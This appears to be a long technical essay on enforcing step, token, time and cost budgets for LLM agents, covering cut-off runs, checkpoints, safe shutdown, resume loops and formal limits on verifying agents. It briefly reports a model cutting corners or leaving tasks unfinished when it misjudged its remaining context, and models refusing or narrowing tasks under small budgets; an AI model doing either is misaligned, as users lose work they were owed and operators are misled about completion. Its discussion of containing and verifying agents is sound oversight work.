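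McFadyen and colleagues also used a progress rule, which ended a run when a separate model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. Without feedback on correctness, the rule stopped at least 92% of runs on four of the five benchmarks. On TerminalBench, 34.5% of runs still reached the token limit.

A good progress rule allows a higher hard cap without many more wasted attempts. In the first retry example, a cap of 20 uses 2.0 attempts on impossible tasks, averaged over all tasks. If a rule recognised half of the impossible tasks after three attempts, and never stopped a solvable one, that average would fall to 0.05 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.15. This is slightly more than with a cap of 10 and no progress rule, but the system would lose 0.07% of tasks instead of 2.5%.

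## Handling a run that reaches its limit

An enforced budget ends a run, but it doesn't control what state the run ends in. The last reply may stop mid-sentence, and an agent may be halfway through changing a set of files. A developer can handle the cutoff better by extracting an answer from the unfinished reasoning, reserving part of the budget for shutting down, and recording that the run didn't finish.

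### What a cut-off run leaves behind

Suppose a token limit ends a reply at "The total is 405", when the full sentence would have been "The total is 405,210." A program that takes the last number in the reply returns 405, and it can't detect the mistake from the text alone. It also has to read the stop reason, which the provider returns with the reply. In the interface that Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes, the stop reason is "max_tokens" if the limit cut the reply off and "end_turn" if the model ended it.

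Cutting off structured output at a limit often makes it invalid. A list in JSON, a common data format, must end with a closing bracket, so a parser raises an error if the bracket is missing. Formats with one item per line have no closing mark, so a parser may not detect the cut. If a model is listing 12 failing tests and reaches the limit after the seventh line, the output is a valid list of seven tests.

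Some programs repair broken output by closing any open quotes and brackets, which is dangerous in a tool call. If the model was writing the database command `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE expired = true` and reached its limit just before `WHERE`, the repaired call would delete every session.

Changes to files can also stop halfway. An agent that renames a function used in eight files may reach its step limit after updating five. Each edit succeeds, so no tool reports an error, and the framework raises an exception only for the limit. In Python, the three outdated files fail only when the affected lines run. A good test suite or the version-control system's list of changed files reveals the partial edit sooner.

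A database can undo partial work if the changes are grouped in one transaction, which it applies completely or not at all. If the agent commits each change separately, a limit that stops the run partway through a transfer can leave $100 subtracted from one account and never added to the other. The log then contains one successful command and no error, so only comparing the totals reveals the problem.

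After a timeout, it may be unclear whether an action happened. For example, a mail server may still send an email after the scaffold stops waiting for its reply. If the scaffold treats the timeout as a failure and tries again, the recipient may get two copies.

A program that outlives the run, such as a test server in the background, is easy to miss. The scaffold has returned a result, so a monitor that watches only the scaffold shows nothing wrong, though a list of running processes would include the program. The first symptom may be that the next run can't start its own server because the old one still occupies the network port.

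### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Research on real-time AI has distinguished interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms since *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991). An interruptible algorithm has a usable result whenever someone stops it, and the result tends to improve with time. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may have nothing to return if it stops earlier. A search for cheap flights that stores the best offer so far is interruptible. A report-writing program that reads sources for 50 minutes and writes for the last ten is a contract algorithm, and stopping it after 45 minutes leaves no report.

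Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with growing limits makes it interruptible. A system could run it with limits of 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and then 40,000 tokens, and keep the answer from the longest finished run. If someone stops the system just before the fourth run ends, it has used almost 75,000 tokens and can return the answer from the 20,000-token run. Once the first run has finished, doubling the limit each time keeps the total tokens used below four times the length of the longest finished run. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein and colleagues) shows how to choose the best sequence of runs, with or without statistical information about the deadline.

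A reasoning model is not interruptible by itself, because a trace that stops halfway usually contains no final answer. It becomes nearly interruptible if the surrounding code can make it answer from the reasoning it has produced so far.

An agent that only looks things up can be interruptible if the scaffold stores its candidate answers. BATS, a web-research system by Liu and colleagues, works this way. It checks each answer the agent proposes against every condition in the question, then continues, changes direction or starts a new attempt. Once any tool budget runs out, another model picks the best of the verified answers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100 uses of each tool, BATS correctly answered 24.6% of the questions in a web-research benchmark, compared with 12.6% for an ordinary agent. A version that stopped at its first verified answer reached 18.7%. The final choice requires a model call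 after the tool budget has run out, so an operator has to reserve tokens and time for it.

An agent that changes files or databases is harder to interrupt. Halfway through the renaming task, the code is worse than it was at the start. Such an agent can always have a usable result only if it keeps unfinished changes separate from the original.

### Forcing an answer when the reasoning budget ends

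The simplest way to get an answer from an unfinished trace is to end the reasoning for the model. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this budget forcing in *s1*. When the trace reaches its limit, the decoding code adds the marker that closes the reasoning, optionally followed by "Final Answer:". The model then writes its best answer.

Muennighoff and colleagues compared enforced budgets with advisory ones. When the decoding code enforced the limit, all five test runs stayed within it. When the prompt stated a token limit, only two of five did, because the model couldn't count tokens reliably even after being trained to. A limit on the number of reasoning steps worked in three of five runs, but the model wrote fewer, longer steps, so its total token count hardly changed.

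Forcing an answer also gets a result from some traces that would never have ended. With a limit of about 30,000 reasoning tokens, the model could still guess when it was stuck in a loop. This added only two correct answers among 500 mathematics problems, two among 198 science questions, and none among 30 contest problems. The same method can lengthen reasoning if the code suppresses the closing marker and adds "Wait", but doing this too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

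In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model's answers are when its reasoning is cut short. They let open models finish reasoning about mathematics and programming problems, then cut the traces at points between 10% and 90% of their length and forced an answer at each cut. Answers were generally more accurate when more of the trace was kept, as they should be for an interruptible algorithm. Because the experiment used traces that had finished, it shows little about answers from traces that would have looped forever.

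A model forced to stop reasoning may continue to reason inside its answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, this made final answers up to ten times as long when reasoning was cut off early. The answer therefore needs its own token limit. If an operator limits reasoning to 10,000 tokens and answers normally take 800, a tenfold increase adds 7,200 tokens that the reasoning limit doesn't cover.

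Wu and colleagues also tried a stricter cutoff that started the answer in the required format, for example by opening the box for a mathematical result. In mathematics, this tended to shorten the answers but lowered accuracy. In programming, it made little difference because the models reasoned in code comments. The smallest model they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, sometimes kept reasoning after giving its answer.

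A forced answer is also easy to mistake for one the model gave after finishing its reasoning. The model ends the answer itself, so the last stop reason is the same as in a normal run. The program that cut off the reasoning has to record that it did so, or the operator can't tell which answers may be guesses.

### Training a model to keep to a requested length

A model that knows the limit from the start can plan for it, like a contract algorithm. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with n between 100 and 4,000, and scored each response with

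score = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |n − actual length|.

If the prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, a correct answer of exactly that length scores 1, and a correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores 0.7. A wrong answer of the requested length scores 0. Training makes high-scoring responses more probable, so the model learns to give correct answers of the requested length.

A second version of the model treats n as a maximum. Wrong answers score 0. A correct answer scores 0.5 at exactly n tokens, more if it is shorter and gradually less if it is longer. Naver, a Korean technology company, used both kinds of score to train a reasoning model with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

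With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, Aggarwal and Welleck's models solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than a model limited by budget forcing. But that model's training had allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens, so stopping it after 512 removes most of its reasoning. The comparison therefore shows the value of planning mainly for very tight budgets.

The average length was within about 3% of the request on mathematics and within 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. Single responses can miss by more, because these figures compare only the average length with the request. If half the responses took 500 tokens and half took 1,500, the measured error for a request of 1,000 would be zero. A requested length is therefore still an advisory budget, even after this training. An operator can ask for 3,000 tokens and enforce a limit of 4,000, so that the model usually finishes by itself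 and the code stops it when it doesn't.

### Showing an agent its remaining budget

An agent's scaffold can report the remaining budget after every step. Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker is a block of text that lists how many times the agent has used each tool and how many uses remain. The scaffold inserts it after each tool result, and the first prompt includes advice on how to search with a large or small budget.

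With a limit of 10 uses per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the web-research benchmark from 10.3% to 12.8%. The untracked agent needed a limit of 100 to reach about the same accuracy, and the tracked agent cost 31% less. Under the same limit of 10, the tracked agent cost about 31% more per question than the untracked one because it used more of its allowed tool calls. The tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three sets of questions, though by only one to three percentage points in most cases.

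Anthropic offers a similar countdown, called a task budget, which was in beta for four of its models in June 2026. The developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for a task, and Anthropic's servers insert the number of remaining tokens into the model's input. The task budget is advisory, so the model may exceed it.

The countdown counts each new token once and excludes the history that the program resends with every call. In Anthropic's example, three calls reduce a budget of 100,000 tokens by 19,000. Over a long run, the model can therefore process far more tokens than the countdown subtracts.

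Anthropic's documentation describes three limits that a developer could easily confuse. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's hosted agents, describes one of them, the session budget.

| Limit | What it covers | Enforced? | What happens when it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `task_budget` | New tokens in a whole task | No | The model usually wraps up, but may continue |
| `max_tokens` | Output of one request | Yes | The reply is incomplete, with the stop reason "max_tokens" |
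| Session budget | Model costs of a session, including sub-agents | Yes, between requests | The session pauses with the stop reason "budget_reached" |

An announced limit can also make a model stop too soon. Anthropic warns that a model may refuse a task, narrow it or return a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding. Wu and colleagues found a similar effect when they told models in the middle of their reasoning to answer faster. On hard problems, some models ended their reasoning within a few tokens and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. When the request came near the end of the reasoning, it sometimes made the output longer because the models discussed the request.

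A model may stop early even when it has room to continue. Fortune (2025) reported that Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it seemed to be nearing the end of its context window, although ample space remained. Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and worked around this by enabling a one-million-token window but capping use at 200,000 tokens. The model then doesn't start finishing up as it nears the real limit, so the scaffold has to start the closing-down work.

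Agents without a countdown can also stop early. Liu and colleagues' ordinary agent stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or was stuck, and the tracker made it continue. This is compatible with the Sonnet 4.5 finding, because Sonnet 4.5 relied on its own wrong estimate, while the tracker supplied an exact count. Before relying on a countdown, an operator can run the same tasks with and without it and compare how many end early.

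### Closing down an agent that acts

In Avilla's demonstration, an agent had to research a market and write a report on a deliberately low budget of $0.10. The session paused after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written any messages. It had spent $0.12 because the request that crosses the limit can finish. After Avilla raised the cap to $5.00, the session resumed where it had stopped, and the agent delivered the report at a total cost of $1.83.

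The scaffold has to reserve part of the budget to get something usable without raising the cap. With a limit of 50 steps, for instance, it could end ordinary work after 45. For the last five, it would remove the editing tools, keep the tools for running tests and undoing changes, and ask for a summary of unfinished work. These five steps count towards the 50, so the limit still holds.

A time budget needs a slightly different calculation, because an operation may still be running when the time reserved for closing down begins. If a run may last 600 seconds, closing down takes up to 60 seconds and one operation takes up to 90, the scaffold must not start an operation after 600 − 60 − 90 = 450 seconds.

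The amount of cleanup needed after a run reaches its limit depends on how the agent was working. A coding agent can work on a separate copy of the project, and the scaffold can replace the original with that copy in a single operation once the tests pass. If the run reaches its limit before then, the original is unchanged. A database transaction gives the same protection, as long as the whole change fits into one transaction.

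Some actions can't be undone, but the scaffold can often make them safe to repeat. "Set the balance to $300" has the same effect whether it runs once or twice, but "add $100" doesn't. Many payment services accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. For an email, the scaffold can write "about to send" in its log before the call and "sent" after it. If only the first entry exists after a crash, the scaffold checks the outbox before sending anything.

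The agent also needs checkpoints, saved records that a later run can continue from. A checkpoint should record the completed actions, where any unfinished changes are, which programs are still running and how much of the budget has been used. The scaffold should save a checkpoint after every completed action, since a crash leaves no time to save one at the end.

When the limit arrives, ordinary code should close the run down, because the model may be stuck or produce no usable summary:

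1. Start no new model or tool calls, and cancel pending ones where possible.
2. Stop every program that the run started.
3. Undo unfinished changes, or keep them apart from the original.
4. Save a final checkpoint that also lists actions whose outcome is unknown.
5. Return "not finished" as the result, with the name of the limit and the location of the checkpoint.

The scaffold should limit the time for each of these operations as well, since a cleanup command can hang like any other.

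A scaffold needs to report "not finished" as a separate status from success and failure. If it reports an unfinished run as a success, another program may publish half a document, and if it reports a failure, someone may discard useful work or repeat actions that already took place. For this reason, Avilla describes "budget_reached" as a pause rather than a failure. According to Anthropic's Agent SDK documentation, a field in the last message of a run shows whether the task succeeded or reached a limit, so a program that reads only the final text will miss this status.

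### Resuming without restoring the loop

Operators often want an unfinished run to continue automatically. The simplest code for this brings the unbounded loop back:

```
while True:
    outcome = run_agent(checkpoint, max_steps=50)
    if outcome == "finished":
        break
```

Each call to the agent stops within 50 steps, provided that each step ends. But the outer loop gives the agent another 50 steps whenever it runs out, and has no counter to limit how often this happens. If the agent keeps undoing and redoing the same edit, the run never finishes, and each round of 50 steps costs $5 at $0.10 per step.

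The repair is to store one total for all the rounds:

```
steps_left = load_steps_left()    # 200 when the task begins
while steps_left > 0:
    grant = min(50, steps_left)
    steps_left = steps_left - grant
    save(steps_left)
    outcome = run_agent(checkpoint, max_steps=grant)
    if outcome == "finished":
        return "finished"
return "not finished"
```

This allows at most four rounds and 200 steps. The code subtracts each grant and saves the new total before the agent starts, so a crash can't return steps to the budget. A crash may lose some unused steps, but that is safer than letting the agent exceed its limit.

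Real programs can make the same mistake with token limits. Anthropic's documentation includes a short program for measuring how many tokens a task needs. Its loop ends only when the stop reason is "end_turn" or a call fails. If a reply reaches the limit of 128,000 tokens, the program adds the incomplete reply to the history and calls the model again with the same limit, so three such replies use 384,000 tokens.

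A countdown can also return to its full value during a task. This happens when a program summarises the history without sending the number of tokens remaining, because Anthropic's servers then no longer have a count of the tokens already used. With a budget of 128,000 tokens and a summary after every 100,000, the countdown would never fall below 28,000, and the model could use several times its budget without receiving any sign of it.

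Retrying an incomplete reply with the same limit may fail again for the same reason. In *Claude agents (Sonnet/Opus 4.6 thinking) frequently hit “maximum token output exceed” error*, a user of Google's developer forum describes a coding agent that exceeded its output limit, retried automatically and often hit the same error again. The report is unverified, but when Muennighoff and colleagues sampled reasoning traces until one fitted within 3,500 tokens, they needed 655 attempts on average. A scaffold should therefore change something before it retries, for example by splitting the task or asking for a shorter answer, and count the retry towards the total budget.

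The task may also have changed by the time a run resumes. Wu and colleagues inserted corrections into unfinished reasoning, and accuracy dropped by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often expressed doubt about the correction and continued with the old version of the problem. Wu and colleagues then added a statement, written in the model's own voice, that the user had verified the change. This solved the issue on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on the harder ones. If files or instructions have changed since the checkpoint, the scaffold should state the changes explicitly, and for hard tasks a fresh start within the remaining budget may be safer.

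Anthropic's session budgets continue from the previous total when a session resumes. Avilla's new cap of $5.00 included the $0.12 already spent, and the service rejected an attempt to lower the cap to $0.01. A separate supervising program can receive a notice when a session reaches its cap, then raise the cap or leave it unchanged. That program needs its own maximum, which it can't raise.

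## Stating what a budget guarantees and what it does not

An enforced budget guarantees that a run will end by a known point, whatever the model writes. Few other claims about an agent hold for every possible output. But the guarantee covers only the length of the run. Other parts of the system determine whether the agent finishes its task, deletes the right files or leaves everything in working order.

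Suppose an agent tidies up a software project. It is allowed at most 50 steps, each with one model call and at most one tool call, and one of its tools deletes files. The scaffold prevents the agent from changing the step counter, and every call has a timeout.

### What the limit rules out

An agent with an enforced budget of 50 steps can't take a 51st, even if a developer replaces the model with a program that picks actions at random. Testing can't provide the same assurance. If the agent runs without a budget and finishes within 50 steps in each of 1,000 tests, the true rate of longer runs could still be about 0.3%, and it could be higher on tasks unlike those tested.

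The limit also holds against the attackers Hou and colleagues consider. These attackers can influence the model's output and the tools' results by supplying prompts, documents and web addresses, but they can't change the agent's code or settings. They can make the agent waste all 50 steps but can't make it take more.

A step limit also caps anything that has a maximum per step, including cost. If an agent is limited to 50 steps, each with one model call and one tool call that time out after a minute, it can use its permission to delete files for at most 100 minutes, provided that the scaffold withdraws the permission afterwards. It can also open at most 50 support tickets, whereas an agent in an unlimited loop could keep opening them until someone noticed.

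### What still fits into 50 steps

A 50-step budget caps harm at 50 times the most harm that one step can do. If the delete tool removes one file per call, the agent can delete at most 50 files. If the tool also accepts folders, a single call can remove the whole project, and cutting the limit from 50 steps to one wouldn't help. Only a narrower permission or a backup can protect against that call.

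A limit on each run doesn't limit the number of runs. With a budget of 50 steps per run and 1,000 runs a day, the agents can take 50,000 steps a day. If one step in 100,000 deletes a file that someone needed, at that rate it happens about every two days, even though every run stays within its budget.

Nor is the limit evidence of useful work, since an agent that lists the same folder 50 times complies with it.

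Stopping a run at its step limit can itself do damage. Suppose the agent has a limit of 50 steps. It lists the project's configuration files in step 1, then replaces each one by deleting the old file in one step and writing the new one in the next. The first 24 replacements take steps 2 to 49. In step 50 the agent deletes the 25th file, and the run ends before it can write the new one. A limit of 49 or 51 would have left every file in place, but the operator couldn't have known that in advance, because nothing about the task makes 50 a worse place to stop than 49.

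This supports the objection that a hard limit cuts behaviour off at an arbitrary point. A scaffold can avoid the problem by preparing each change on a copy, but then the copy protects the project, whatever the limit. The budget still guarantees that the run ends, but an operator who cares about the files needs a second guarantee, proved separately.

### "Never", "eventually" and "by step 50"

In formal verification, which proves properties of programs mathematically, "safety" has a narrow meaning. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the agent never deletes a file outside the `build` folder. Any violation happens at a definite step, and the log up to that step is enough to prove it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent eventually deletes all temporary files. The log of an unfinished run can't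 prove that this property was violated, because the agent might still delete the files later.

"The run is over by step 50" is a safety property in this sense, because a 51st step would visibly violate it. It also implies one liveness property, that the run eventually ends. Other claims about the agent need separate proofs.

| Claim about the agent | Kind of claim | Does the 50-step limit prove it? |
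|---|---|---|
| It takes no 51st step | Over by a fixed point | Yes |
| Its run ends | Eventually | Yes, because every call has a timeout |
| It deletes at most 50 files | Never | Only if one call can delete only one file |
| It deletes nothing outside `build` | Never | No |
| It removes all temporary files | Eventually | No |
| The project works when the run ends | State at the end | No, and the cut can make it false |

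Stopping a run early can't make a claim that the agent never does something false. If the agent would delete nothing outside `build` in 200 steps, it also deletes nothing outside `build` in the first 50. But stopping early can make a claim about the final state false. The missing configuration file would have been harmless if the run had continued, because the agent was about to replace it.

Whether a program stays within a limit depends on how it works as well as on its results. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves this with a "slow copy" of a program, which wastes a fixed number of steps and then does what the original does. Both compute the same results, but only the original meets the limit. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's results, so it doesn't rule out checking a step limit. An operator who switches to a more careful model may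 also see more runs fail. If the new model reads every file twice before making the same edits, it may reach the limit before finishing them.

### How a limit makes checking possible

Checking a program before it runs is harder than monitoring it while it runs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) analyses a gatekeeper that does the former and requires evidence a machine can check in finite time. With no time limit, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation of a "never" rule by running the program until the forbidden action occurs, but no method can confirm every program that complies. If the rule is that a program must eventually answer every request, no method can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation.

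One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. If the program is limited to 50 numbers, we can check that it is safe. Every even number from 4 to 102 is the sum of two primes, so the limited program never performs the forbidden action.

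A gatekeeper can always decide whether a program finishes within a time limit by running it for that long. An agent is harder to check because its next action depends on a model whose output the gatekeeper can't predict. To guarantee something for every possible output, the gatekeeper has to consider every sequence of actions. If the agent can choose between 10 actions at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 actions. A machine that checks a billion sequences per second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to check them all.

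Tool results increase the number of possible runs. If every action can either succeed or fail, each step has 20 possibilities and there are about 10⁶⁵ runs. This count still assumes a fixed menu of actions with two possible results each. If a tool can return text of any length, the number of possible runs is infinite, even with the step limit. A checker therefore also needs a maximum length for tool results and a time limit for any script the agent can start.

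### Why a cleverer checker doesn't remove the cost

Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is right about every program must spend about the whole time budget on some programs. The proof uses a variant of the program Contrary, which runs the checker on its own text and performs the forbidden action only if the checker returns "permitted". Any answer that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is therefore wrong, so a correct checker must take so long that the program runs out of steps first.

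Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs built this way, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the whole budget was right every time. The other seven, including one that ran each program for half the budget, were always wrong.

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) considers systems that can answer "don't know" when asked whether a program stops within T steps. An accurate and trusted system must give that answer for some program unless it runs for nearly T steps itself, even though there is a short proof that the program doesn't stop in time.

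Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed none of any length. Random instructions are a poor model of an agent's code, so these rates don't apply to agents. They suggest, though, that short tests are more useful against accidents than against attackers, who can delay the harmful action until the test is over.

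In the worst case, checking a program in advance takes about as much computation as running it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks forbidden actions. If an agent samples its output, the real run may also take different actions from the sandbox run. The scaffold therefore has to replay the exact actions from the sandbox run or apply the sandbox's rules to the real run.

### Restrictions that make checking practical

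A checker can avoid most of the 10⁵⁰ sequences by tracking states. Many sequences lead to the same state, and the checker needs to examine each state only once. It starts from the first state, applies each of the 10 actions, and adds any new states to a list. It then does the same for each state on the list. If everything relevant about the project fits into 1,000 possible states, the checker applies at most 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 actions, however long the run is.

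The number of states can still become very large. If the agent handles 30 files and each can be unsaved, backed up or deleted, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, combinations. But if each action affects only one file, and the rule is that the agent must back up a file before deleting it, the checker can consider each file separately and needs only three states.

Some rules can be checked without a search. If the delete tool rejects every path outside `build`, and no other tool can delete files, then no single action can delete a file outside `build`, and neither can any sequence of actions, however long. The developer only has to check each of the 10 actions, and the proof doesn't depend on the budget.

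The budget makes checking possible in principle, but restricting the actions usually makes it practical. The two work together when the rule involves an amount, as with the cap of 50 deleted files.

A tool that runs arbitrary shell commands breaks this arrangement. It counts as one action on the menu, but its effect depends on text the model writes, so a command may delete files without using the delete tool. A developer who wants a checkable agent has to replace the shell tool with tools whose effects are narrow and known, or confine it to a sandbox with narrow permissions.

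Restrictions also exclude agents that would have behaved well. Pérez-Acle measured this on small artificial systems, using a rule that accepted a system only if it contained no forbidden action anywhere. The rule never accepted an unsafe system, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe systems with three states and 47.3% of those with five. The same rule would take the delete tool away from the tidying agent, which would be easy to check but would leave the agent unable to do its job. A list of permitted folders would block less of its useful work.

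The wording of a rule also matters. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a program meets by visibly doing something, such as calling an audit function, because a finite record can prove that it has complied. For example, once the backup is in the log, the log can prove compliance with "The agent makes a full backup before its first deletion", but no finite log can prove compliance with "The agent never deletes anything important".

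### What established systems do at the limit

Other parts of computing have relied on limits for a long time, and most of them also define what happens afterwards.

Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, charges a fee called gas for every operation. Each transaction has a gas limit. If the gas runs out, the network reverses all the changes that the transaction made, but the sender still pays for the gas used. A program that calls another gives it part of its own remaining gas, so nested calls can't raise the transaction's limit. The network can reverse the changes because a transaction changes only data that the network stores. Stopping an agent when its budget runs out can't undo an email it has already sent.

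The eBPF verifier in Linux checks small programs before they run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It traces the possible paths through a program and rejects the program unless it can establish that every path is safe. The verifier has its own budget, and rejects a program if it has processed about a million instructions without reaching a conclusion. Pérez-Acle uses the verifier as an example of a checker that excludes some safe programs in exchange for a reliable verdict on the others. A rejected program never starts, so there is nothing to clean up.

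A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts a device unless the software resets the counter regularly. It catches software that hangs, and the restart returns the device to a known starting state. But it doesn't limit the total running time, because a faulty loop may keep resetting the counter. If progress messages reset the watchdog, an agent that sends one every minute could run forever.

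Worst-case execution time analysis gives a stronger guarantee than a time cut-off, because it can show that code will finish its work by a deadline, not only that it will have stopped. Engineers use it for devices such as airbag controllers, where a late answer is useless. They establish the maximum number of times each loop can run, combine these limits with a model of the processor, and calculate the longest time the code can take. If that time is 4 milliseconds and the deadline is 10, the code will finish in time on every permitted input.

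| System | What happens at the limit | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum gas | The network reverses the transaction | As before the transaction, minus the fee |
| eBPF verifier | Linux refuses to load the program | Unchanged |
| Watchdog timer | The device restarts | A known starting state |
| Worst-case execution time analysis | The code has already finished | The intended result |
| Typical agent step limit | The framework raises an error | Whatever the last action left |

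Agent scaffolds usually lack a defined safe state after a budget cuts off a run. They also tend to lack what makes such a state possible, which is a single layer that all outside actions pass through and tools whose effects that layer can undo or refuse. Ethereum and eBPF were designed around these restrictions. Much of a coding agent's usefulness comes from not having them, which is a serious argument against copying either system completely but a weaker one against defining a safe state for the actions that can do the most damage.

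The main result of execution time analysis also doesn't apply to agents, because a developer can calculate the longest time 50 steps can take, but not how many steps it will take to fix an arbitrary bug.

### Bounded duration in proposals for provably safe AI

Some researchers want to give AI systems mathematical guarantees about harm, and their proposals include limits on duration. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts: a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

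Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a verified system for a fixed period. At the end, it has to pass verification again, and if it doesn't, it shuts down or switches to a safe mode. A shorter period makes verification easier because the verifier has fewer future steps to consider. They also list hardware that works only for a limited time among the simpler measures that could be useful soon.

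A short period also limits the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 95% for 50 steps and 37% for 1,000. Renewing the system every 50 steps doesn't raise the bound for 1,000 steps unless the checks between periods find and correct errors, because twenty periods still cover 1,000 steps.

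Unlike most agent frameworks, the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues covers what happens after a system is stopped. They point out that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so a backup system has to bring the car to a safe state first. The budget then needs to leave enough time for the backup to work.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system should always be certain to halt. They call a system aligned if a judge function, which they assume is available, approves every output. By Rice's theorem, no method can decide for every program whether it is aligned in this sense. They propose making alignment decidable by building systems that must reach a final state, for example by using a global counter.

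Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to make every question about its output decidable. For example, a program could take an even number greater than 2 and report whether it is the sum of two primes. It halts on every input, but it reports "no" for some input only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The question becomes decidable if the number of possible inputs is finite, as in Melo and colleagues' example of a network with inputs of fixed length. A known time limit also makes it decidable, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in that time.

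Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable question may still be impractical to answer, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned. Directly checking a network with L bits of input takes 2ᴸ tests. They give 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable scale, but that covers only ten characters of ordinary text, and a machine performing a billion tests per second would need about 38 million years to finish. Pérez-Acle's theorem on time budgets also suggests that answering a decidable question may be impractical, since it shows that some programs have no reliable shortcut.

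Melo and colleagues also propose giving the AI a utility function, a score that it tries to maximise, with a penalty that rises over time and eventually exceeds any reward. A penalty can meet both conditions without making the AI stop. Suppose success is worth 100 and the penalty levels off just above 100. Once the penalty has almost stopped growing, an agent that hasn't succeeded loses almost nothing by trying again, so it may continue forever. They suggest an exponential penalty, which doesn't level off, but this works only if the AI actually maximises the function, whereas a counter in the scaffold works regardless of what the AI maximises.

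The most useful suggestion for agent developers may be their smaller proposal to keep the number of final states low, perhaps around 32, so that human specialists can examine each one. A step limit that can stop an agent after any action allows far more final states than that, while a scaffold that either restores the original files or installs a completed version allows two kinds.

### A model statement of guarantee

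A statement such as "the agent has a 50-step limit" leaves the reader to guess what follows from it. For the tidying agent, a fuller version could read:

> Whatever the model writes and whatever its tools return, one run makes at most 50 model calls and 50 tool calls and ends within 110 minutes. It removes at most 50 files from the project, all in the `build` folder. Afterwards the project is either unchanged or contains a version that passed the test suite, and the run's status is "finished" or "not finished".

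The statement holds under these assumptions:

1. **Counter:** The scaffold subtracts a step before each model call, including retries, and allows at most one tool call per step. Neither the agent nor anything it starts can change the counter.
2. **Time:** A separate process ends every call after 60 seconds, which gives at most 100 minutes for 50 steps. It allows another 10 minutes for the tests and closing down.
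3. **Deletion:** The delete tool removes one file per call and refuses any path that leads outside `build`. No other tool can delete, move or overwrite files.
4. **Final state:** The agent works on a copy. The scaffold replaces the original in a single operation, and only if the agent has finished and the tests pass.
5. **End of the run:** The agent and its programs run in a container that the scaffold shuts down at the end. No other program restarts the run with a new counter.
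6. **Platform:** The operating system, the clock and the container software work as specified.

The statement doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish, that the tests cover everything important, or that nobody needed the deleted files. It also applies to only one run, so an operator who starts 1,000 runs a day needs a separate limit for the total.
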